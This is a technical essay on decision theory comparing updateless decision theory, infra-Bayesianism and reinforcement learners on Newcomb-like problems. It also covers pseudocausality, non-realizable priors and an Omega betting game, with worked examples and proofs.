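Now consider an agent that has a single policy-dependent hypothesis and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which appeared in August 2009 according to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*. People now call it updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule for an algorithm that has to choose a mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs:

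$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\,U(E).$$

Here $M(f,E)$ is the probability of the course of events $E$ if the algorithm implements the mapping $f$, and $U(E)$ is the utility of $E$. The algorithm finds the best mapping before it reads its input, then returns the output that this mapping assigns to the input, without further calculation.

Gelb defines the correct policy for a Newcomb-like problem by the same formula, with losses instead of utilities. The agent with one policy-dependent hypothesis therefore chooses the correct policy by definition in all three cases, without needing a set of distributions or a worst case.

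| Agent | Newcomb | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidential | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| Maxmin over predictions, contradictions allowed | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Infra-Bayesian | One box | Refuse | Pay |
| Expected utility over policies | One box | Refuse | Pay |

The third row gives the results for a set of probabilities without the rule about contradictions. Suppose the agent leaves the prediction open, and wrong predictions have the outcomes they would have in the story. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case is then an empty box whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes guarantees 1,000 and taking one guarantees 0. In counterfactual mugging, the worst case is a predictor that expects a refusal, so paying has an expected cost of 50 and refusing costs nothing. In XOR blackmail, the worst expected cost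 is 10,990 for paying and 10,000 for refusing. The agent therefore takes both boxes in the first problem and refuses to pay in the other two, as causal decision theory recommends.

Pessimism isn't essential either. An agent that assumes the best prediction rather than the worst makes the same choices if contradictions get an infinitely negative reward, because a wrong prediction that the agent might contradict can then never be the best case. In Newcomb's problem, this agent values taking one box at a million and taking both at 1,000. It also refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. These choices follow from the rule that a prediction has to match the policy, whatever the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

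But comparing whole policies is not enough. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) proves that a causal agent gets the same values whether it considers intervening on its next action or on its whole future policy. Neither intervention changes the predictor's earlier guess, so the probabilities of what the agent finds must also depend on its policy.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* also describes a variant that puts a monetary value on this dependence. Before choosing, the agent may pay 300,000 for a contract that charges it 2,000 if it takes both boxes. Suppose the predictor guesses after the agent has decided whether to sign. A causal agent should sign, because the contract makes taking both boxes unprofitable, and it then leaves with 700,000 rather than 1,000. An agent whose hypothesis links the contents of the box to its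 policy takes one box without a contract and leaves with 1,000,000.

Of the three problems, Newcomb's is the weakest test of that link. Gelb points out that her model of the problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment, much like the version that Aryal and colleagues tested, so a standard reinforcement learning agent with that hypothesis also takes one box. The other two problems are harder for such an agent. Agents who receive the blackmailer's letter lose 1,000 if they pay and a million if they refuse. When the mugger's coin lands heads, agents lose 100 if they pay and nothing if they refuse. An agent whose hypothesis is an environment that reproduces these results will pay the blackmailer and refuse the mugger, and both choices are wrong by the engineer's standard.

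### A single round with the light machine

The agreement between the last two rows of the table doesn't extend to every problem. With the light machine, the best policy is to press right on green and left on red. It earns 9.1, because the operator then makes the light green with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. Always pressing left earns 2.

Gelb's construction counts a contradiction as the best possible result, which here is the reward of 11 for pressing left on green. Suppose the agent follows the best policy but the operator wrongly predicts that it will always press left. The light is green with probability 0.1, and the agent then presses right, which contradicts the prediction and so counts as 11. Otherwise the light is red, and the agent presses left and earns 1. The value is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, which is below 9.1, so this wrong prediction is the worst case.

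Always pressing left is also worth 2 in the model. In a single round, the infra-Bayesian agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that actually earns 9.1 and one that earns 2. The agent that maximizes expected utility over policies picks the policy that earns 9.1. Using a set does some harm here, because the set includes a prediction that the rules exclude, and the penalty for contradicting that prediction is too small to remove it.

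An infinite Nirvana reward repairs this, because even a 0.1 chance of it rules out the wrong prediction. Repetition also works, because a predictor that keeps making the same mistake loses more of its probability each round, and two rounds are enough to break the tie.

### Whether the answer was built in

Critics of the Nirvana device object that it returns only what the modeller put into it. The modeller decides that certain combinations of policy and prediction shouldn't count, and gives them infinite reward so that they don't affect the minimum. It would be simpler to exclude them directly. The infinite reward may make it look as though the agent worked out something that the modeller had already decided.

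When the rules are known, this objection is correct. Crossing out every combination in which the prediction differs from the policy leaves one entry for each policy, and picking the best entry is ordinary expected utility maximization over policies. Writing down Gelb's model also requires knowing the rule of the problem, and that rule is enough to calculate the best policy directly. Replacing infinite reward with an empty set or with missing probability answers the complaint that infinity is arbitrary, but the modeller still has to specify which transitions are impossible.

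One could also keep Bayesian beliefs and combine them with updateless decision theory. When a Bayesian agent does badly because it uses causal decision theory, the fault is in that theory, and changing the decision rule would fix it without changing how the agent represents belief.

Kosoy told Filan that updateless decision theory had no formal mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. That is too strong for problems with known rules, since McAllister's formula is precise once someone supplies the probabilities $M(f,E)$. The complaint is stronger if it is about where those probabilities come from. Functional decision theory, for instance, requires supposing that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. The referee in *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that we have no good models for supposing something mathematically impossible, since anything follows from a contradiction.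 Gelb's construction never has to describe what happens after a contradiction, because the branch ends there. But it needs the predictor's behaviour for every policy as an input, and an agent given the same input can use McAllister's formula without supposing anything impossible.

The sets do add a way to express dependence on a policy using parts that depend only on actions. Each prediction is an ordinary environment, except that some of its branches end in contradiction. None of these environments responds to the agent's policy. The dependence comes from taking the minimum over them, because changing the policy can change which one is worst. Diffractor and Vanessa use this to meet their requirement that the theory cover Newcomb-like problems.

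The benefit is easiest to see after an observation. Suppose the mugger's coin has landed heads. For each prediction, the infra-Bayesian update stores the expected loss from tails, which is 0 if the predictor expects payment and 0.495 if it expects refusal. If the agent pays, the total loss is 0.5 under the first prediction and 0.495 under the second, where paying contradicts the prediction and only the stored loss remains. If the agent refuses, the total is 0 under the first prediction and 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.990 under the second. The larger total is 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays.

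The infra-Bayesian agent reaches that decision by comparing two actions after the coin has landed, without a contract or going back to a plan. Kosoy told Filan that counterfactual mugging is a perfect example of how updating each distribution separately makes an agent abandon its original policy. An agent with one policy-dependent hypothesis also avoids abandoning its policy if it settles on that policy first, as with the light machine. The infra-Bayesian agent updates here in the same way as it would on Ellsberg's urn.

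The construction doesn't make the problem smaller, because the hidden state has to hold a complete policy. With two actions and two possible observations, a two-step round has 8 deterministic policies, a four-step round has 32,768, and a five-step round has more than two billion. Both agents need the predictor's response to each policy.

Kosoy's main reply to the objection is to ask what model an agent would arrive at if it met the same problem repeatedly. She told Filan that discussions of these problems usually begin by describing how the predictor works. The agent she has in mind doesn't start out knowing the problem's rule, so nobody can simply exclude the wrong cases for it.

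## Repeated Newcomb-like problems and what can be learned

Kosoy objects that causal and evidential decision theory both assume the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form the theory needs, so she prefers to test agents that have to learn the rules over many rounds. On her account, a standard reinforcement learner learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem but fails in repeated counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. An infra-Bayesian agent approaches the best reward in all three, and in every other repeated problem that meets a condition called pseudocausality. If she is right, the objection that the modeller built in the answer is much weaker.

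### What ordinary learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) works out what standard learners do when rewards depend on the policy as well as the action. In one example, a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so careful driving looks good. Once the car always drives carefully and everyone knows it, people cut it off, and the trial results no longer apply.

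The learners in their analysis are value-based. Such a learner estimates the future reward of each action in each state, updates the estimates from experience and mostly takes the action with the highest one. It also explores, trying other actions now and then, but less and less often. Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the expected future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent follows the policy $\pi$ and the environment responds to $\pi$. The policy is ratifiable if

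$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a \mid s) = \max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s)$$

for every state $s$. In words, given that the agent has this policy, no action would do better than the ones it takes.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner's value estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only the actions that look best. If a policy isn't ratifiable, some other action does better under that policy, and the learner discovers this by exploring and moves away from the policy.

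In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability $p$. The opaque box holds 10 when full and the transparent one holds 5. Taking one box therefore earns $10p$ on average and taking both earns $10p + 5$. The policy as a whole earns

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,$$

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But a learner that takes one box 99% of the time finds that this earns 9.9, while its occasional attempts at taking both earn 14.9. It shifts towards taking both, the box is full less often, and the gap of 5 in favour of both boxes remains at every $p$. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5.

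In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be, and the agent earns 10 if it is in the other city. Choosing a city by a fair coin flip is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always takes the action that looks best, apart from a shrinking amount of exploration, can't keep choosing evenly between the cities, so its policy doesn't converge.

The result for Newcomb's problem seems to contradict Kosoy, who says that ordinary learners come to take one box. The difference lies in what the predictor foresees. As Bell and colleagues note, if it predicts the action itself and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary environment, as in Gelb's model, and the learner comes to take one box. The same distinction changes the outcome in XOR blackmail but not in counterfactual mugging:

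| What the predictor foresees | Newcomb | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probability of each action | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| The action itself | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| *Best policy* | *One box* | *Refuse* | *Pay* |

If the blackmailer knows only the probabilities of the learner's actions, the learner's choice after the letter arrives is independent of whether there are termites, so refusing always looks cheaper. If the blackmailer foresees the action itself, every refusal comes with termites, and the learner learns to pay. The mugger's reward arrives on tails, when the agent has no choice to make, so the learner never credits the reward to paying on heads. The same algorithm therefore behaves roughly like a causal agent with the first kind of predictor and like an evidential agent with the second, and in both cases it gets at least one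 of the three problems wrong.

Later work on performative reinforcement learning has found the same gap between stable and best policies. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment that it brings about, which is close to being ratifiable. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), the learner draws a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. However abruptly the environment reacts, a simple algorithm then reaches a weak form of stability that compares actions only in the states the current policy visits. Stability against arbitrary alternative policies can be impossible even with mixtures, because transitions between states may change with the policy. Stability is also the wrong target for Newcomb's problem. Mandal's comparison doesn't credit an alternative policy with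 its own effect on the environment, so taking both boxes is stable and taking one is not.

### When the transparent box stays empty

Infra-Bayesian agents have their own weakness in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do this gets the million, while one that would take both boxes finds the second one empty.

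Gelb's model again stores a predicted policy in the hidden state and ends any branch where an action contradicts that policy. The loss is 0 for a payoff of 1,000,000, 0.999 for a payoff of 1,000, and 1 for a payoff of 0.

| If empty, take | If full, take | True loss | Loss in the model | Worst prediction: if empty / if full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 0 | 1 | One / both |
| One | Both | 1 | 1 | One / both |
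| Both | One | 0 | 0.999 | Both / both |
| Both | Both | 0.999 | 0.999 | Both / both |

If the predictor wrongly expects the agent in the third row to take both boxes when the second is full, it leaves that box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. It could contradict the prediction only by taking one box when the second is full, which it never gets the chance to do. No probability disappears, so the wrong prediction counts in full. Under the model, this agent therefore scores no better than the agent in the fourth row, although it actually earns a million and the other earns 1,000. Two rounds were enough to break a similar tie with the light machine, but here the same wrong prediction can go uncontradicted for any number of rounds.

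Pseudocausality is the condition that rules this out. Let $S_\pi$ be the set of histories that have positive probability when the agent follows $\pi$ and the predictor foresees it, and let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of histories whose actions fit $\pi^*$, as before. A Newcomb-like problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$S_\pi \subseteq C_{\pi^*} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is optimal.}$$

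So an agent with a worse policy must, with positive probability, reach a situation where it does something it would not have done under $\pi^*$.

The transparent-box problem has two optimal policies, in the first and third rows of the table, and both fail. An agent following the second-row policy sees an empty box and takes only that box, as it would under the first-row policy. An agent following the fourth-row policy sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as it would under the third-row policy. The policies in each pair differ only in what to do when the box is full, which an agent following the worse policy never sees.

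The problem becomes pseudocausal if the predictor's rule is reversed, so that it leaves the second box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is now to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full, which earns 1,001,000. This agent never sees an empty box either, but a wrong prediction would show it one, and the agent would then prove the prediction wrong by taking only one box. The best policy in the model is also the true best policy. An agent can thus benefit from planning for a situation that never occurs, provided that a wrong prediction would bring it about.

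### A little noise

Gelb also considers a predictor that sometimes errs in the agent's favour. With probability $\varepsilon$, it fills the box even if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it full. Under any such policy, the agent now occasionally sees a full box, so the problem becomes pseudocausal. Taking one box remains best if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.999.

Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rescale the losses so that 1,001,000, now the largest possible prize, has loss 0. Both of the policies below take both boxes if the second is empty. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent in the middle column to take both when it is full, the box is full 1% of the time anyway, the agent takes one, and that branch ends. If the predictor makes this mistake in $m$ rounds, only $0.99^m$ of the probability remains. The worst number of mistakes gives the following average losses per round:

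| Rounds | Take one if full | Take both if full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

The true losses are 0.001 and 0.989, so the model comes to match the problem, but slowly. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If the predictor errs once in a million rounds, the worst-case loss of the better policy takes about 3.7 million rounds to fall to 0.1. In practice, a problem that barely meets the condition may be little better than one that fails it.

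### The theorem on repeated problems

Gelb's general result covers an agent that plays the same Newcomb-like problem forever. Each round has a fixed number of steps, the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and its policies don't randomize. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives round $k$, counting from 0, the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Let $L^*$ be the lowest true expected loss in one round and $\ell_\gamma(\pi)$ the discounted loss that the model assigns to the policy $\pi$. If the problem is pseudocausal, then

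$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\, \min_\pi \ell_\gamma(\pi) = L^*.$$

Moreover, if the agent's policy for each $\gamma$ gets closer and closer to the model's minimum loss as $\gamma$ approaches 1, its true loss approaches $L^*$. So an agent that does well according to the model and cares enough about the future also does well in the actual problem.

The proof has three steps:

1. As in a single round, the model never rates a policy better than it truly is, so $\ell_\gamma(\pi)$ is at least $L^*$ for every policy.
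2. Let the agent play $\pi^*$ in every round, and call a prediction harmful if it gives the agent a loss above $L^*$ in that round. Suppose that a harmful prediction lost no probability. Every history it allows would then fit $\pi^*$, so by pseudocausality the predicted policy would be optimal and the loss would be $L^*$, which is a contradiction. Each harmful prediction therefore leaves a total probability below 1. There are finitely many predictions, so some number $q < 1$ bounds what any harmful one leaves.
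3. After $m$ harmful predictions, at most $q^m$ of the probability remains, so the total loss is at most $q^m$. It is also at most $1 - \gamma^m + \gamma^m L^*$, because the harmful rounds cost at most 1 each and the others at most $L^*$. If $m$ is large, the loss is close to 0 by the first bound. If $m$ is small, it approaches $L^*$ by the second as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

With the noisy transparent box, $q$ is 0.99. Without noise it would be 1, and the third step would give nothing.

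The theorem only partly answers the charge of triviality. It concerns the optimal policy for a single model, and writing that model requires knowing the predictor's rule. A learner would need a prior over many such models and an algorithm that does nearly as well as if it had known the right one. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for algorithms to meet rather than an algorithm. At the time of her reply, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good guarantee for models with hidden states, which are needed for counterfactual mugging, though she thought it very likely that such an algorithm exists.

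The result also doesn't cover the predictor that Bell and colleagues consider, which knows the agent's probabilities but not its action. In Death in Damascus, an agent that can't randomize always meets Death, while one that tosses a coin survives half the time.

### Is the excluded case unfair?

Kosoy thinks agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal. Every decision theory needs a fairness criterion, since someone can always invent a problem that rewards a silly trait, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. She would add pseudocausality to the criterion because a learning agent has to drop any hypothesis under which its observations are impossible, and act on the others. To succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal, it would sometimes have to keep following a plan made under a hypothesis that its observations had just refuted.

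A critic of the theory replied that he expects learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulty. He sees the transparent box as evidence that the construction only returns what the modeller put in, rather than as an odd exception. An agent that expects to take both boxes finds that expectation confirmed, and so does one that expects to take one. Kosoy answered that there is probably a theorem showing the task to be impossible, but she did not state or prove one.

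Her argument works best when the decisive situation never arises under any policy. In one of her examples, a light is always red, and the predictor fills a box only if the agent would act in a certain way after green. An agent that did see green would have good reason to doubt everything it believed about the game. In the ordinary transparent-box problem, by contrast, an agent with the best policy sees a full box every round, which is consistent with a correct description of the problem. The infra-Bayesian agent has difficulty because its model also allows a predictor who is wrong forever.

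Kosoy later qualified her position, saying that an agent would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of this problem under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a variant of the theory that describes the world without giving the agent a special place in it. Pseudocausality is therefore a limit of only one form of the theory. The learning theory of the physicalist form still has to be worked out.

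### Trial and error over whole policies

Kosoy concedes that a much simpler learner can also solve these repeated problems. It treats each complete policy for a round as one option in a bandit problem and uses Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose rewards an adversary may choose. Exp3 keeps a weight for each option and draws options roughly in proportion to the weights. It then multiplies the drawn option's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward divided by the probability of drawing that option.

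If the predictor foresees the policy drawn for each round, every policy has a fixed average reward and the learner converges on the best one. It takes one box, refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. It even solves the noiseless transparent box problem, because whenever it draws a policy of taking one box if it sees a full box, the predictor fills the box. So having to learn doesn't by itself prevent an agent from solving problems that aren't pseudocausal. This learner succeeds because it follows the policy it drew until the round ends, without revising its beliefs during the round.

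Exp3 does worse against a predictor that knows only the probabilities of the draw. In the Newcomb problem of Bell and colleagues, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one at every $p$, so the algorithm shifts its weight towards both and ends up earning 5 per round. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer make the point generally in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). If an agent judges itself by what the other action would have earned with the same boxes, it has to take both, which lowers its actual reward. A simple fix is to follow one deterministic policy for many rounds before comparing it with another, because long stretches of taking one box earn 10 per round and long stretches of taking both earn 5.

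Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a more refined method that also judges whole policies. Their algorithm changes a policy slightly in different directions, measures how the total reward responds, and adjusts the policy accordingly. In the same Newcomb problem, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the reward from 7.5 to 8, so such a learner moves towards taking one box, although at $p = 0.5$ a value-based learner values one box at 5 and both at 10. They prove that their algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, where the reward being optimized includes a bonus for randomizing. The proof requires this bonus to be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response to the policy. It also assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that the agent visits every state often enough, so it doesn't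 cover discontinuous predictors, such as the one with the transparent boxes.

Kosoy objects that Exp3 relies on blind trial and error, whereas an intelligent agent should exploit regularities in the world. Ignoring those regularities makes learning slow when there are many policies. With $K$ policies and rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees that Exp3's average reward over $n$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2K \ln K / n}$ below that of the best policy. Bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 1,100 rounds for four policies, about 68 million for the 32,768 policies of a four-step round with two actions and two observations, and about 9 trillion for the two billion policies of a five-step round. If the policies have nothing in common, any algorithm needs more rounds as $K$ grows.

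Different policies usually have something in common. In a five-step round, the agent can face 31 possible situations. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy and pays 1/31 for each situation in which the planned action matches a hidden list. A learner that treats policies as unrelated would try about a billion of them, on average, before finding the one that matches everywhere. It would need at most 32 rounds if it knew that the total payment is a sum over situations, because it could then change one planned action at a time and see whether the payment rises or falls.

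Kosoy expects infra-Bayesian agents to learn at a speed that depends on the complexity of the predictor's rule rather than the number of policies. But a Bayesian with policy-dependent hypotheses could use the same 32 rounds, because that calculation doesn't involve a set of distributions or a worst case. Learning faster from structure therefore improves on blind trial and error, but it improves on classical theory only if the agent can describe part of the predictor's behaviour and has no accurate probabilities for the rest.

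## The argument from non-realizability

Kosoy thinks that every agent in the real world can describe only part of it and has no accurate probabilities for the rest. She argues that Bayesian theory is inadequate for such agents because its guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. No agent can hold a hypothesis as complex as a world that contains the agent itself, so the guarantees don't cover agents in the real world.

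A setting is realizable if the agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Gelb opens her exposition in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* with this condition. She cites Blackwell and Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem, which guarantees that in a realizable setting, the agent's predictions about what will happen under its own policy converge to the true probabilities. The agent may still be wrong about what would have happened under other policies. If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, the theorem doesn't apply.

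### What survives when the prior is wrong

Gelb's example of a wrong prior is an agent that watches coin tosses, assumes the coin has a fixed bias and treats every bias as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it follows Laplace's rule of succession and gives heads the probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, this probability approaches one half, which Gelb counts as a reasonable approximation. She then considers tosses that come in runs of doubling length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

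| Run just ended | Heads so far | Tosses so far | Probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 0.67 | 32 tails |

At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that is about to disappear. It needs about a third of the new run to correct this, so in the run of 1,024 heads it favours tails for the first 341 tosses. Kosoy told Filan that some guarantees for wrong priors exist if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means it settles into stable long-run probabilities. She considers that assumption unrealistic. These tosses don't satisfy it, because the share of heads keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

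One guarantee survives even here. Score a forecaster by adding up $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to each outcome that occurred, and call the total $L$. A Bayesian mixture $\varphi$ that gives the hypothesis $\mu_k$ the weight $w_k$ assigns every sequence at least $w_k$ times the probability that $\mu_k$ assigns it. Therefore

$$L(\varphi) \le L(\mu_k) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_k}$$

on any data at all, true hypothesis or not. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, gives this bound for countable lists of hypotheses. Laplace's rule mixes a continuum of biases, and the extra term becomes $\log_2(n+1)$. After ten runs, or 1,023 tosses, the best fixed bias has a total of 939 and Laplace's rule 944, while a constant forecast of one half has 1,023. So the agent does almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, but they are all bad. If it instead applied Laplace's rule to whether each toss repeats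 the one before, its total would be about 82. The example is a good warning about narrow priors, but a Bayesian can fix it by adding one more kind of hypothesis.

Good prediction does not always require a grain of truth. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) points out that a mixture over coins with rational biases also learns to predict coins with irrational biases, and that a suitable mixture over finite-memory processes predicts every stationary process.

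Guarantees without realizability are harder to get for actions than for predictions. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Bayesian predictions have bounded loss without realizability, but the existing proofs that an agent acts optimally still assume it. A forecaster's score depends only on what happened, whereas the quality of a choice also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, one of which carries a penalty, and its observations don't depend on its choice. The observations happen to spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long reward if the agent keeps taking the penalized action until a certain turn. When the reward fails to arrive, a new promise appears. If the agent's prior makes honest promises by far the most likely source of such messages,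 the Bayes-optimal agent keeps taking the penalized action for a substantial part of its life. The prior is contrived, and an infra-Bayesian agent with a similarly contrived prior might be misled by the messages too. Still, the example shows that an agent can choose badly for a long time in an environment outside its class. The first premise is therefore about right for action, though too strong for prediction.

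### Whether a world fits inside an agent

Kosoy gave Filan two reasons for the second premise. First, an agent with a perfect prediction of its own next action could read the prediction and do the opposite. Second, an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each one must require less computation than the agent does.

Storing an exact description of the world is much easier than using it, so self-describing programs are weaker counterexamples than they look. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, so an agent can store an exact description of itself. If the world follows simple laws from a simple beginning, a short program can describe all of it, including the agent. But to find out what the described agent will do, the real one generally has to run the description, and by the time it finishes, it is too late to act on the answer. Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian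 method that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, has the same limitation. As Diffractor and Vanessa note, running it would take a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and none of its hypotheses contains such a device.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly solved this problem with "reflective oracles", which let several agents include one another among their hypotheses. Kosoy called this solution fragile because the agents must start with the same type of oracle and prior.

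A reader of Gelb's text objected that learning a hypothesis may not require running it. Suppose a learner has to find out which of two rules is being used to give each network of points a number. The first rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner can choose the network, it can pick one in which every pair of points is linked, where the first rule gives the total number of points and the second gives 1.

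Kosoy accepted the point but called it mostly immaterial. She finds it extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses could be practical to specify, feasible to learn and broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe. Nobody has proved this, but the example gives little reason to doubt it, because even after the learner identifies the rule, it can't compute the number for the next large network. So the second premise is convincing if it means that an agent can't calculate what a complete true hypothesis implies, but wrong if it means that an agent can't store or identify a true hypothesis.

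### Omega's betting game

An agent whose hypotheses leave out part of the truth does worst when that part responds to the agent. Gelb's main example has two yes-no questions with independent answers, each "yes" with probability one half. Omega can predict the answers and the opponent's bets, and it chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet "yes", bet "no" or refuse, winning 1.1 for a right bet and losing 1 for a wrong one.

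Gelb's Bayesian, Bob, expects to be right half the time, so he values a bet at 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and takes it. But whatever answers he has in mind, both are right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask a question he will get wrong, so his expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 per round. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but together guarantee a loss. The term is a little loose here, because Bob still wins one round in four and his loss is close to certain only in the long run.

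The infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, has a set with every distribution that keeps the answers as described, whatever rule Omega uses to pick the question.

| Policy | Omega picks at random | Worst case over Ingrid's set |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on either question | 0.05 | −0.475 |
| Bet on one question, refuse the other | 0.025 | −0.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

The second policy has the lowest worst-case payoff, because if Ingrid would bet on just one question, Omega can ask it only when she would be wrong. Ingrid refuses both questions and loses nothing.

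No member of her set would recommend that. Take any single distribution in which the bet doesn't affect Omega's choice, and let $p$ be the probability, given the question asked, that its answer is "yes". Betting on the likelier answer earns

$$1.1\max(p, 1-p) - \big(1 - \max(p, 1-p)\big) = 2.1\max(p, 1-p) - 1 \;\ge\; 0.05.$$

Under every member of the set, refusing is therefore at least 0.05 worse than the best bet. Putting a prior on the set doesn't change this, because the resulting average is also a member.

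Experience doesn't help a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all of this kind. After losing 750 bets out of 1,000, it still has a single distribution for the next round, and by the same calculation it expects some bet to earn at least 0.05. It may switch its answers, but Omega foresees the switch. It keeps betting unless it expects that refusing to bet would improve its results in later rounds.

### When the set is indispensable

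A bettor with a fair coin that Omega can't predict doesn't need to refuse. If the bettor tosses the coin after hearing the question and bets accordingly, the bet is right with probability one half whichever question Omega asks. This earns 0.05 per round on average against any Omega, while Ingrid earns 0. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because every bet has an expected value of 0.05 if Omega picks at random.

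Refusing can also be the best choice under a single hypothesis, if that hypothesis is policy-dependent. Suppose a Bayesian believes that Omega reads the policy and, whenever possible, asks a question the bettor will get wrong. The right-hand column of the table then gives the expected utilities of the three policies, and refusing has the highest. Gelb writes that Bob must either lose or give up the assumption that his bet doesn't influence the real answer, which would commit him to an odd causal structure. But under this hypothesis, Bob's policy influences only which question Omega asks, not the answer to it, and this is how the game works.

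The set therefore does something that none of its members can do exactly when the maxmin policy is not the best policy under any member. As on the earlier menu of A, B and C, this requires the two sides of the minimax theorem to differ:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu} E_\mu[R_\pi] = 0 \;<\; 0.05 = \min_{\mu}\max_{\pi} E_\mu[R_\pi],$$

where $\pi$ runs over policies without a coin. A private coin makes the two sides equal. So Ingrid's set is indispensable only if she has no coin that is safe from Omega and her individual hypotheses can't refer to her policy.

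The second condition is easy to remove on paper. For any law and any fixed reward, one can assign each policy the worst distribution in its set, which gives a single policy-dependent hypothesis that ranks the policies the same way. But that hypothesis commits the agent to much more than the set does. In the betting game, it implies that Omega is hostile. If Omega picks at random, a bettor might win 50 of its first 100 bets, and this record is about 1.8 million times less likely under the hostile hypothesis than under random choice. The set allows both hostile and random behaviour, so the record doesn't count against it.

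### Deterministic policies

Whether the agent has a private coin is partly a mathematical choice. Diffractor and Vanessa use only deterministic policies, partly because infinite Nirvana reward fails for an agent that randomizes. They also argue that a randomized policy requires random bits that the environment can't observe or interfere with, which an agent that is part of the world can't assume it has.

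In Diffractor and Vanessa's framework, an agent can still randomize by choosing an input for a random number generator and acting on the output. But the generator is part of the environment, so the agent's hypotheses must describe it and can allow for its faults. They mention a tiny robot with room only for a fast, insecure generator, and a chip that produces too many zeros in a strong magnetic field.

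With a generator available, Ingrid's choice depends on what she believes about it. If her law implies that Omega can't predict the output, tossing guarantees 0.05 and she bets. If the law leaves open whether Omega can predict it, the worst case is −0.475 again and she refuses. If she can put a probability $s$ on Omega predicting it, tossing is worth

$$0.05(1-s) - 0.475s = 0.05 - 0.525s,$$

which is positive as long as $s$ is below about 0.095. Treating the generator as part of the environment is more general than assuming perfect private randomness, and for an agent that faces a powerful predictor it is also more realistic. It doesn't justify refusing in every case, though. Many computers have random number generators that most opponents can't predict, and an agent that ignored this would give up 0.05 per round for nothing.

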